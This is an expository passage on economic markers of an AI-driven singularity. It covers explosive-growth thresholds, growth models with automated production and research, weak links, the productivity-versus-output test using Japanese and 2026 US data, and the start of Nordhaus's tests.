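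As with AI capability, past data cannot confirm that output is heading for either type. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses a measurable threshold of more than 30% annual growth in world output, about ten times the present rate.

| Annual growth | Time for output to double | Output after ten years, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 |
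| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

An economy could pass the 30% threshold without a Type I explosion, for example if its growth rate jumped to 40% and stayed there. A Type I explosion could also stay below the threshold for more than a century. This would happen if growth started at 3% and the rate itself rose by 2% a year (3%, 3.06%, 3.12% and so on).

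The threshold can also produce false positives. Guyana's output grew by more than 60% in 2022 because the country was expanding oil production, which is a good reason to apply the test to the whole world. Even world output could pass the threshold in a rebound. If output fell by a quarter in one year and recovered in the next, growth in the second year would be 33%. A stricter test would also require output to be well above its previous peak.

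### Machines that build machines

At present, an economy can't keep growing just by adding machines, because it also needs people to work with them. A builder with two excavators digs little more than a builder with one. Sustained growth depends on technology that makes workers more productive, and this technology has improved by about 2% a year in developed countries.

The question in Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which they revised in September 2025, is what happens if machines can replace workers well enough to drive growth on their own. The condition is an elasticity of substitution above 1 between capital and labour, so that more machines can make up for a shortage of people. In the simplest case, a robot can do everything a worker can, including building robots. Once robots do nearly all the work, output is proportional to capital:

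Y = AK,

where Y is output, K is capital and A is the yearly output from one unit of capital. If the economy invests a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate sA − δ.

Suppose $100 worth of machines produces $60 of output a year. The economy invests a quarter of that, or $15, while $5 worth of machines wears out, so the stock of machines grows by $10, or 10%. Next year there are $110 worth of machines, and they produce $66, so growth is again 10%. This economy has jumped to a higher growth rate, but its growth isn't accelerating.

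The new rate depends heavily on how much the robots cost. The world now produces roughly $33 of output a year for every $100 of capital. With that ratio and the same investment, a fully automated economy would grow by only about 3% a year. The newsletter Faster, Please describes a small model by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in which growth exceeds 30% if an AI system can do one person's work for less than $15,000 a year and the economy invests at least 20% of its output.

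Growth accelerates if the machines also get better. In Aghion and colleagues' formula, output grows at a rate of g + sA − δ when A rises at a steady rate g. If A rises by 2% a year in the example above, growth starts at about 12%, reaches 22% after 25 years and 30% after 40 years, and continues to climb. This Type I explosion requires only that machines replace people in production, not that technology advance faster than before.

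Land and other natural resources could stop the acceleration, since machines cannot make more of them. Trammell and Korinek put these resources' share of income below 5%. If the share stays fixed at 5%, growth settles at 1/0.05 = 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with about 1.5 times today, when capital receives roughly a third of income. With technology advancing by 1% a year, output would grow by 20% a year instead of 1.5%. This would not be a Type I or Type II explosion or pass Davidson's threshold, but output would double in less than four years.

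Even this pace has physical limits. Sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use. If energy use grew by 20% a year along with output, it would equal that amount in about half a century.

### Machines that also do the research

Machines can start a more powerful feedback loop by doing research, because better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines find still better technology. Aghion and colleagues write this as

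A' = KA^φ,

where A is now the level of technology and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps with new discoveries. They prove that a Type II explosion follows whenever φ is above 0, even if the production of ordinary goods still needs people.

That condition is hard to meet. With no duplication of effort, φ equals 1 − β, where β measures how much harder ideas become to find, so β would have to be below 1. Trammell and Korinek also allow for duplication and arrive at the same condition as for software, that the returns ratio λ/β must be above 1. They cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and others that the ratio is only about 1/3 for research across the whole economy. With that ratio, automating research alone would raise long-run growth in output per person from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grew by 1% a year.

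Research could still speed up greatly for a while. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total computing power of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling about every ten months. Five more years at that pace would allow about 640 million virtual researchers. During such a surge, these researchers might invent the robots that automate production, so the long-run result for research alone may never apply.

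The ratio could also be higher for AI researchers than for people. A company can run many copies of its best model, whereas a growing human profession has to recruit less able people. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that correcting for this raises the ratio to about 3/5, which is still below 1. For semiconductors, Trammell and Korinek calculate a ratio of about 5, assuming that the industry's progress came only from its own research. But some improvements come from experience in making and using things, and a virtual researcher can't get that experience any faster than the economy produces it.

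The need for profit might also limit growth. A company invests in an invention because it expects to earn money before someone makes a better one. If AI produced rival inventions immediately, the company might not invest. Aghion and colleagues have a model in which automating part of the research process slows growth for this reason.

Automating production and research together makes an explosion much easier to reach. If every task in the economy could at least partly replace every other, with an elasticity of exactly 1, growth would explode when

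ξ/(1 − α) > β,

where α is the share of production tasks that machines do and ξ is their share of research tasks. If β is 3, for instance, machines would have to do just over three-quarters of the tasks in each. If they did all the production, any value of β would do, as long as machines also contributed to research.

### A singularity in six years

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors that help one another. Better chips speed up software research, for example, and better software helps people design chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

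In a simplified case, the number of AI researchers depends on the efficiency of their software, the efficiency of the chips and the quantity of chips. Suppose that doubling research effort eventually leads to 0.6 of a doubling in software efficiency, 0.3 in chip efficiency and, through higher output, 0.2 in the quantity of chips. Together these give 1.1 doublings in the number of AI researchers, so each doubling of effort produces more than one further doubling, which none of the three loops would do alone.

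Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity (a Type II explosion) within six years.

The six-year figure does not give a calendar date, because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which Anthropic had not reached in October 2026. The result also depends on the returns to research, and estimates for software alone range from well below 1 to well above 1. Still, the 5% figure is surprising because it suggests that fairly little automation outside software could matter a great deal, by letting AI improve the chips and the wider economy that support its own research.

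In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that a broad economic boost also requires people to deploy the new AI throughout the economy. An intelligence explosion inside one company would not automatically meet this condition.

### Cost disease and weak links

In 1967, the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services with slower productivity growth expand, a pattern now called *Baumol's cost disease*. If food became ten times cheaper, households would eat a little more but spend most of the savings on other things, such as rent and childcare. Food's share of spending would fall, so further progress in farming would add less and less to total output.

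Aghion and colleagues apply the same idea to automation. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Tasks that only people can do are then *weak links* that limit output, however cheap everything else becomes.

In the strictest case, every product in the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. Suppose machines do some of the tasks at no cost, and the workers who used to do them move to the remaining tasks.

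| Share of tasks that machines do | Highest possible output, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | No limit |

Most of the gain in output from automation comes from automating the last few tasks. Automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, and so does raising the automated share from 98% to 99%.

With fixed proportions, growth therefore depends on how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year, output grows by about 2% a year, even as the economy approaches full automation. To keep growth at 30% a year, the human share would have to shrink by 23% a year, for example from 50% of tasks to less than 4% in ten years. In a simulation with less rigid proportions, Aghion and colleagues also find steady growth, and the capital share settles at about one-third even though machines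 end up doing almost everything.

This helps explain how weak links can be real even though Davidson and colleagues find that they do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The two sides can agree on the mechanism while disagreeing about how fast automation will advance.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the history of US automation to estimate that speed. They find that, for individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. The main benefit of automation therefore comes from moving tasks from people to machines, whose productivity grows faster, and this benefit takes time to accumulate. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), their results suggest that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable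 after 2100.

The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change. The larger uncertainty is whether past automation is a good guide to AI, which might take over many kinds of task within a few years. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, although he expects this to take decades. He wrote the article before joining Anthropic's paid staff in June.

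New kinds of work could also keep people essential, as they have in the past. For example, the number of web developers grew while machines took over older jobs. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that match all of them can also do any new task a person could do. This reply applies only to full automation, because until then new tasks can keep adding weak links.

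### Growth at the speed of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that some work isn't a weak link. He calls work a *bottleneck* if output cannot keep growing unless there is more of this work or its value rises without limit. Producing energy is a likely example. Other work is *supplementary*, because output can keep growing while the amount of it stays the same. His examples include hospitality, crafts and academic economics. If he is right, people could keep doing supplementary work indefinitely without holding back growth.

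Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. The economy then automates every bottleneck, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does the science, output grows faster, at a rate of

g_Q(1 + 1/β),

where g_Q is the growth rate of computing power. With β = 3 and computing power growing by 20% a year, output grows by about 27% a year. Growth is steady in the long run, so the model has neither a Type I nor a Type II explosion.

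However, Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a constant rate. Suppose the economy instead spends a fixed share of its output on new computers. Then better technology lets the same computers produce more output, which pays for more computers, which improve technology further. Computing power grows faster as it increases, which leads to a Type II explosion. Restrepo himself says that a growth explosion would require computing power to explode. His disagreement with Davidson and colleagues is therefore largely about whether economic growth can speed up chip production.

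Ruling out a singularity also doesn't rule out explosive growth in Davidson's sense. Computing power that doubles every ten months grows by about 130% a year. Chip production can't keep growing that fast once it takes up a large part of the economy, but output growth could be much slower and still exceed the 30% threshold.

### A capabilities explosion with 4 to 5% growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. Yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They are responding to much higher forecasts from the AI industry. Amodei has mentioned 10 to 15%, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

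Growth of 4 to 5% would still be remarkable, doubling output in about 16 years instead of 35. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their forecast is compatible with a later explosion. It mainly contradicts the idea that rapid progress in AI must soon produce equally rapid growth in output.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), presents three scenarios for the years up to 2030 that show how much automation double-digit growth might require. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in the modest scenario, and GDP rises by 8% in the substantial one. Growth reaches 15% a year, still only half of Davidson's threshold, in the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is then unemployed, and labour's share of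 income falls from 60% to 45%.

Other economists also expect little change, even with very capable AI. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports forecasts for a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The median economist expected growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050. AI experts expected 3.7% and 5.3%.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists pointed out that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that businesses are slow to adopt new tools. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

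In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu answers the objection that explosive growth has no precedent. Growth accelerated after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, so another acceleration would fit the longer history. Poorer countries have also often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those countries could copy existing technology, but it does show that people can build factories and change jobs fast enough for double-digit growth. A leading economy lacks a supply of new inventions to adopt at that speed, and AI research might provide one.

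Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also considers stagnation plausible, since population growth is slowing and ideas are getting harder to find. In the expert survey he consulted, all the respondents thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. But the respondents were not asked directly about explosive growth, and they saw data only for the twentieth century.

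### Tenfold faster research, the same GDP

AI research could become ten times faster while GDP growth hardly moves. Suppose, for example, that output would grow by 2% a year without AI, and that $2 of every $100 spent on production pays for work that AI can do. Businesses hand a tenth of that work over to AI each year.

At the old pace of research, AI's productivity at this work doubles every year. In the first year, out of every $100 of work, businesses hand 20 cents' worth to AI, which does it for 10 cents. This saves 10 cents in every $100, so the economy can produce about 0.1% more.

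Now suppose research becomes ten times faster, so AI's productivity doubles ten times in the first year, to 1,024 times its starting level. The same 20 cents' worth of work now costs almost nothing, but that saves at most 20 cents. GDP grows by 2.2% instead of 2.1%.

| After | AI's total addition to output at the old pace | With research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10% | 0.20% |
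| 5 years | 0.98% | 1.01% |
| 10 years | 2.04% | 2.04% |

After ten years, the two economies are almost exactly the same size. Better AI cannot save more than the $2 that people used to spend on the work it does.

The result would change if faster research made AI capable of more kinds of work. If AI could do $50 worth of the work instead of $2, and businesses adopted it over the same ten years, output would double on top of its normal growth, and the economy would grow by an average of about 9% a year. Even if AI could do only $2 worth, growth could be faster if AI helped people invent better ways of doing the other $98 worth or if businesses adopted it more quickly. Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies similar factors within individual fields of research: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Benchmark scores mainly measure how productive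 AI is at the tasks.

Explosive growth in output would be a late marker of an intelligence explosion that begins in software. Trammell and Korinek note that the theory predicts little warning in conventional economic data, so low growth today can neither refute nor support it.

The way statisticians count AI's output could also make a large difference to measured growth. Import AI describes an estimate that the US "AI economy" was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjustment for quality. Its revenue grew far more slowly because prices were falling. If revenue stayed at $250 billion while the quantity rose 27-fold, the increase alone would add more than 20% to a $30 trillion economy at the first year's prices, but less than 1% at the second year's prices.

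The United States averages the two methods, which would give about 11%. In practice the effect would be smaller, because much of AI's output goes into other companies' products, and GDP counts only the final product. Still, a country could report double-digit growth in a year when most of its economy had barely changed, because its statisticians had changed how they measure AI's quality.

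## Productivity growth that exceeds output growth

Another proposed marker of the singularity is the point when labour productivity, or output per unit of work, starts to grow faster than output and does so permanently.

This marker has no known originator. Kurzweil came close to proposing it in a 2024 passage that FAI quotes. He reasoned that if technology causes net job losses, people will work fewer hours for a given output, so productivity must rise markedly. But he was trying to explain why productivity hadn't risen, and he did not offer the comparison of productivity growth with output growth as a test for the singularity.

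President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission in 1964 because productivity seemed to be rising so fast that it might outstrip the demand for labour (Autor and Salomons, 2017, *Robocalypse Now*). The commission concluded that automation did not threaten employment, but it still recommended a guaranteed minimum income for families and government jobs for people who could not find other work.

### What the comparison measures

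Output Y is output per hour P multiplied by hours worked H. If these grow at the rates g_Y, g_P and g_H, then

1 + g_Y = (1 + g_P)(1 + g_H).

For small rates, output growth is roughly productivity growth plus growth in total hours worked. Whether the rates are small or large, an economy meets the marker if and only if total hours worked fall.

| Output | Productivity | Hours worked | Does the economy meet the marker? |
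|---|---|---|---|
| +2% | +3% | −1.0% | Yes |
| +30% | +32% | −1.5% | Yes |
| −1% | 0% | −1.0% | Yes |
| +30% | +29% | +0.8% | No |

An economy meets this marker whenever total hours worked fall, however fast output grows, so the marker can be measured from hours alone. For example, an economy that shrinks by 1% without any technical progress meets it, while one that grows by 30% does not if people work slightly more.

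The idea behind this marker is probably that machines will produce more and more with less and less human help. But machines can also transform an economy without reducing the hours people work. If everyone became a hundred times as productive and worked the same hours, output would also rise a hundredfold, and the two growth rates would be equal.

### Total factor productivity

"Productivity" can also mean total factor productivity, which makes the marker much harder to meet. In a standard model, output is

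Y = T K^α H^(1 − α),

where T is total factor productivity, K is capital and α is the capital share. For small rates,

g_Y ≈ g_T + αg_K + (1 − α)g_H.

Productivity (T) grows faster than output (Y) only if αg_K + (1 − α)g_H is negative, which means that combined capital and labour inputs must shrink. With a capital share (α) of one-third, a 3% fall in hours reduces combined inputs by 2%. If capital grows by 6% or more, it fully offsets this reduction and the economy does not meet the marker.

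An AI boom is likely to fail this marker for this reason. Carollo, Crane and colleagues, who are Federal Reserve staff, report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that US investment in data centres and their equipment has climbed sharply. In the earlier example of robots that build more robots, output and capital both grow by 10% a year, so total factor productivity does not grow. That economy falls short of the marker by ten percentage points, however few people work in it.

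Even an intelligence explosion confined to software might not meet this marker. If better software let the same people and chips produce twice as much, inputs would be unchanged, and total factor productivity would grow exactly as fast as output. In practice, statisticians count much software spending as investment, so measured capital would probably rise and productivity would grow more slowly than output.

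### If AI agents count as workers

US statisticians count only the hours people work, whether as employees, business owners or unpaid family workers. An AI agent enters the accounts as capital, or as a service one company buys from another. Some people describe agents as digital workers, and counting them as workers could reverse the result.

Suppose people work 100 hours and produce 100 units of output. A year later, people work 90 hours, AI agents work 60, and output is 120 units. If only human hours count, output per hour has risen by 33%, more than the 20% growth in output, so the economy meets the marker. If the agents' hours count too, total hours have risen from 100 to 150 and output per hour has fallen by 20%, so the economy does not meet it.

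Nobody has settled how to count an hour of an agent's work, either. An agent may do in one hour what takes a person eight. If statisticians recorded this as one hour, faster agents would raise productivity, but if they recorded it as eight, faster agents would raise hours worked. Under either rule, the economy could meet the marker only if the total recorded hours of people and agents fell, whereas one would expect them to rise in an AI boom.

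### Hours that fall forever

Productivity growth can permanently exceed output growth without human work disappearing, because hours can fall every year and still level off above zero. Suppose people work 100 billion hours now, and the excess over 60 billion shrinks by 5% a year. Hours are 98 billion after one year, 84 billion after ten, 63 billion after fifty and 60.2 billion after a hundred. This economy meets the marker every year, but people never work less than 60% of today's hours.

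Hours approach zero only if the yearly percentage falls add up to infinity. In this example they add up to about 51%, so hours level off above zero. A steady fall of 1% a year does meet the condition, and it halves hours about every 69 years. If the marker is meant to indicate the end of human work, it therefore needs to require a minimum gap between the two growth rates, as well as permanence.

If paid work ended completely, the marker would be undefined, because output per hour cannot be calculated when hours are zero.

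No finite record can show that productivity growth will permanently exceed output growth. Hours worked could rise next year even after falling for a century, and under a strict reading of "permanently", one year of rising hours is enough for an economy to fail the marker.

Mass unemployment might make productivity grow faster than output only temporarily. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If cognitive workers supplied half of all hours, and nobody else worked more, total hours would fall by about 10%. Productivity would grow faster than output while hours fell, but the two growth rates would match once unemployment stopped rising, even if output kept growing at the scenario's 15% a year and none of the unemployed found work again.

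### Why people work less

Japan met the marker between 1990 and 2019, a period of slow growth. Its output rose by roughly 30% while total hours worked fell by about 13%, so output per hour rose by about half.

| Japan | 1990 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 to 64 | 86 million | 75 million | −13% |
| Workers of any age per 100 people aged 15 to 64 | 73 | 90 | +23% |
| Yearly hours per worker | 2,031 | 1,644 | −19% |
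| Total hours | 127 billion | 111 billion | −13% |

Ageing is only part of the explanation. The number of people of working age fell, but so many women and older people took jobs that the number of workers rose from about 62 million to 67 million. Total hours fell because each worker worked less, as Japan was shortening its standard working week from 48 hours to 40 and part-time jobs became more common. Ageing alone would have had a larger effect in a country where most people who could work already did.

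People also choose more leisure as they get richer. According to *The coming of peak gross domestic product*, Americans worked more than 1,000 hours a year per person in the first decade of the twentieth century and fewer than 800 by the early 1960s. The population more than doubled over that period, so total hours rose, and total output grew faster than productivity. The United States therefore did not meet the marker, but it would have if the marker compared productivity with output per person. A definition of the marker has to specify which measure of output it uses.

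Technology can reduce the hours people work without automating their jobs. FAI calls this a "leisure shock" and cites a 2021 paper by Mark Aguiar and others, which suggests that better video games have led young men to work less. If AI companions and entertainment had a similar effect, the economy might meet the marker without any employer replacing workers with machines.

Productivity growth can exceed output growth by a wide margin in a recession. In spring 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the US economy, output outside farming fell at an annual rate of about 37% and hours worked at about 43%, according to official figures from that September. Productivity therefore rose at an annual rate of about 10%. Restaurants, hotels and other services with low output per hour closed first, which raised the average.

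### Industries and whole countries

Individual industries often meet the marker for decades. US farm output nearly tripled in the seventy years after 1948 while farm labour fell by roughly three-quarters, so output per hour rose more than tenfold. Total factor productivity grew at almost the same rate as output, because the combined quantity of labour, land, machines and materials hardly changed. Most of the people who left farming, or their children, found other work.

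Autor and Salomons tested whether this pattern is general. They compared productivity growth with changes in employment in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007, first for whole countries and then for individual industries. They also estimated how productivity growth in one industry affected jobs in the others.

When an industry became more productive, its own employment fell. But higher productivity also raised incomes and spending, which created more jobs elsewhere than the industry lost. The net gain was only a few percentage points of employment in more than three decades. Population growth raised employment far more, with the number of workers rising roughly in step with the number of people.

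Workers moved from manufacturing and farming into services, which have many high-skill jobs, such as those in health and finance, and many low-skill jobs, such as cleaning, but fewer in between. Automation can therefore do lasting harm to some groups of workers even when total employment does not fall.

These results do not directly show how often countries meet the marker, because Autor and Salomons counted jobs, not hours, and a country can add jobs while total hours fall, as Japan did. The data also end long before generative AI, and some of the measured productivity growth may come from companies moving production abroad.

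They are still a good reason not to apply the marker to one industry. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that labour productivity in the US information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy overall. If hours worked in that sector also fell, it would have met the marker, as farming did. One would then have to check whether people had found as much work elsewhere.

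### When machines can do every paid task

The writer Calum Chace expects that machines will eventually be able to do everything people do for money better, faster and more cheaply. He calls this point the *economic singularity*. People would still raise children and pursue hobbies, but employers would have no reason to pay them.

Chace says he coined the term "economic singularity", although *The Economic Singularity* (Zhou, 2026) traces another use to the American writer Steven Hill, who was concerned with insecure work on digital platforms. The economist William Nordhaus uses the term to mean rapid growth driven by automation.

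Unlike Chace's definition, which depends on what machines can do and at what price, the productivity marker depends on how much people work. If Chace's singularity arrived, working hours would fall as employers switched to machines, so the economy would meet the marker for as long as the switch lasted. But Japan met the marker without machines that could do every job, so meeting it doesn't show that Chace's singularity has arrived.

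The condition that machines be cheaper than people depends on wages, which can change. Someone who loses work to a machine that costs $20 an hour might take the job back for $15. Machines would therefore have to cost less than the lowest wage people would accept, not just less than today's wages. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall after full automation, because workers would receive a much smaller share of a much larger total income.

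Many economists reply that Chace commits the *lump of labour fallacy*, the mistake of assuming there is a fixed amount of work to do. They argue that when machines take over one job, the economy expands and new jobs appear. Chace answers in Forbes (2025), much as Trammell and Korinek do, that machines might do the new jobs too, and adds that machines are improving much faster than people.

Economic theory allows either outcome. Autor and Salomons describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which the loss of old tasks encourages the creation of new ones for people, so that labour can keep its share of income. In a model by Daniel Susskind, no such tasks appear and automation gradually takes over all work. So far, the historical record fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's model better. But past machines could not do most of the new tasks, so the record does not test Chace's premise.

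Total hours worked can be the same in an economy that destroys and replaces many jobs as in one where little changes. Cai Fang, a Chinese economist whose work Zhou describes, proposes counting lost jobs by subtracting the net increase in urban employment from the number of new urban jobs. If cities create 12 million jobs in a year but urban employment rises by only 5 million, 7 million jobs have disappeared. By this measure, job destruction in China has grown over the past decade or so, while job creation has been fairly stable. The measure includes job losses from every cause, however, and Cai sees no significant employment shock from AI in China yet.

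### US output, hours and jobs in 2026

The latest US figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in December. The table gives annualized percentage changes for the quarter and for the period since 2019.

| Sector and period | Output | Hours | Productivity | Meets the marker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses outside farming, third quarter of 2026 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 | No |
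| The same, compared with a year earlier | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | No |
| The same, since late 2019 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 | No |
| All businesses, including farms, third quarter of 2026 | 5.1 | −0.2 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Manufacturing, since late 2019 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Makers of non-durable goods, compared with a year earlier | −1.8 | −0.7 | −1.0 | Yes |

Most of the cases that meet this marker are not signs of a technological revolution. Manufacturing meets it because it has stagnated for seven years while hours worked fell slightly. Makers of non-durable goods, such as food and paper, meet it even though their output and productivity both fell. The US business sector met it for a single quarter, and only if one includes farms.

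A quarter's result can also depend on revisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity outside farming grew at a rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, then raised this to 4.9% a month later. It lowered the growth in hours by only 0.1 points, from a slight rise to no change, but another downward revision of that size would make the sector pass. The yearly figure is steadier. In November, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first put it at 2.1%, and the bureau later raised it to 2.4%.

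Productivity grew 4.9%, the fastest rate since the third quarter of 2020, but growth has averaged 2.3% since late 2019. That average is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle and barely above the 2.2% average since 1947.

AI probably explains little of the recent pickup in productivity so far. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup likely reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They find that AI's effects on the labour market have been small and somewhat mixed, and that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Their paper came out in November, but they did most of the analysis in June, so it may miss some recent effects. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but that this explains little of the overall pickup, most of which comes from a few industries.

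AI is not the obvious explanation for flat hours either. In February, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy* that job creation had been near zero over the previous year and that the labour force had hardly grown. When few additional people are looking for work, a small shock is enough to make hours fall.

The evidence of an effect on particular groups is stronger. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software company. After adjusting for changes that affected whole firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers had stayed stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations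 where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it, and the result held when they excluded technology firms.

An effect of this size would barely change the total hours worked nationally. If these young workers supplied 3% of all hours, losing 16% of their work would reduce the total by about 0.5%, even if none of them found other work. The marker would therefore be slow to show the kind of change best supported by current evidence.

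Although financial markets had reacted strongly to AI news, a July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) also found only limited signs of a broad transformation in output and labour data. The note was written to set out what to monitor in case this changes.

### A practical test

A usable version of the marker would replace "permanently" with a fixed period, such as ten years, and compare similar points in the business cycle so that a recession at either end does not distort the result. It would also require a minimum gap between productivity growth and output growth, such as one percentage point a year. At that gap, hours worked would fall by nearly 10% in ten years, far more than revisions to the data could explain.

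The test should cover a whole country, or preferably the world, because hours worked in one country can also fall when companies move work abroad. Researchers would then divide the fall in hours into the three parts used for Japan: the number of people of working age, the share of them in work, and hours per worker. A fall in the number of people of working age would not count, because it results from ageing rather than AI.

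Separating lost work from chosen leisure is harder. If employers want less labour, hours and hourly pay should both tend to fall. If people want more free time, hours should fall while pay rises. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had mostly adjusted by employing fewer young people, with little change in pay, so wages may react too late to show the difference. Surveys that ask people whether they want to work more would help.

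Finally, output would have to grow faster than it did before AI, or a long decline could pass the test. This condition adds the growth rate, which the original marker leaves out. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* similarly uses several indicators, with rules for judging how strong the evidence from each one is.

Japan from 1990 to 2019 would fail this test, because hours fell by only about 0.5% a year and growth was slower than before. The United States would fail too, because Americans now work more hours in total than in late 2019.

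## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If machines take over production, other statistics besides hours worked should change. For example, owners of capital should receive a larger share of national income, and businesses should put a larger share of their investment into computers and software. William Nordhaus (2017) turned predictions of this kind into six tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* and applied them to US data.

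Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as the point when progress in information technology and AI crosses "some boundary, after which economic growth will rise rapidly". He puts the boundary at growth of 20% a year.

Better computers alone cannot bring an economy to a singularity. They already process information millions of billions of times faster and more cheaply than the best human calculators of the nineteenth century, yet output grows by only a few percent a year because people also need food, energy and materials. For Nordhaus, a singularity depends on whether information can replace these other things, either in what consumers buy or in how businesses produce.

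### The demand route

Growth could speed up if consumers spent a growing share of their money on the products of fast-improving industries. Nordhaus calls this "growth euphoria", the opposite of Baumol's cost disease. Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in information industries and not at all elsewhere. If consumers spend 20% of their money on information, total consumption grows by about 2% a year. At 50% it grows by 5%, and at 100% by 10%. Total consumption can never grow faster than the fastest industry, so this shift in spending cannot lead to a singularity.

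The US economy has not taken this route. Nordhaus compared prices and spending for 89 categories of consumption since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share of spending slightly, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six groups of information products did gain share, but he found no consistent sign that falling prices were the reason.

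### The supply route and the elasticity of substitution

On the supply side, businesses replace workers with *information capital* (computers, software and similar assets). Higher output lets them buy more of it, as in the earlier example of robots that build more robots. Whether this leads to a singularity depends on how easily information capital can replace labour.

The *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labour is the percentage by which businesses increase their machines per worker when machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. If the elasticity is 2, they use 2% more machines per worker, so machines take a larger share of their spending. If it is 0.5, they use only 0.5% more, and the machines' share falls. If it is 1, the shares stay the same.

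A standard production function shows why the value 1 is a threshold:

Y = (0.4K^ρ + 0.6L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Y is output, K is machinery (counting both number and quality), L is labour and σ is the elasticity. Y, K and L all start at 1, with the owners of machines receiving 40% of income. For σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = K^0.4 L^0.6. The table shows what happens if machinery increases and labour stays the same.

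| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the machinery | Capital share | Output with 10,000 times the machinery | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 0.7% | 1.67 | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 6.3 | 40% | 40 | 40% |
| 1.25 | 10.6 | 63% | 297 | 81% |
| 2 | 21 | 87% | 1,648 | 99% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding machinery can raise output by at most two-thirds, because there are too few workers to use it. If the elasticity is above 1, adding machinery can raise output without limit, and almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

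Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant number of workers and information capital that improves by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeds the range of his chart. Output stays finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion. Workers' share of income shrinks toward zero, but total income grows so fast that their wages are rising by 200% a year by year 80.

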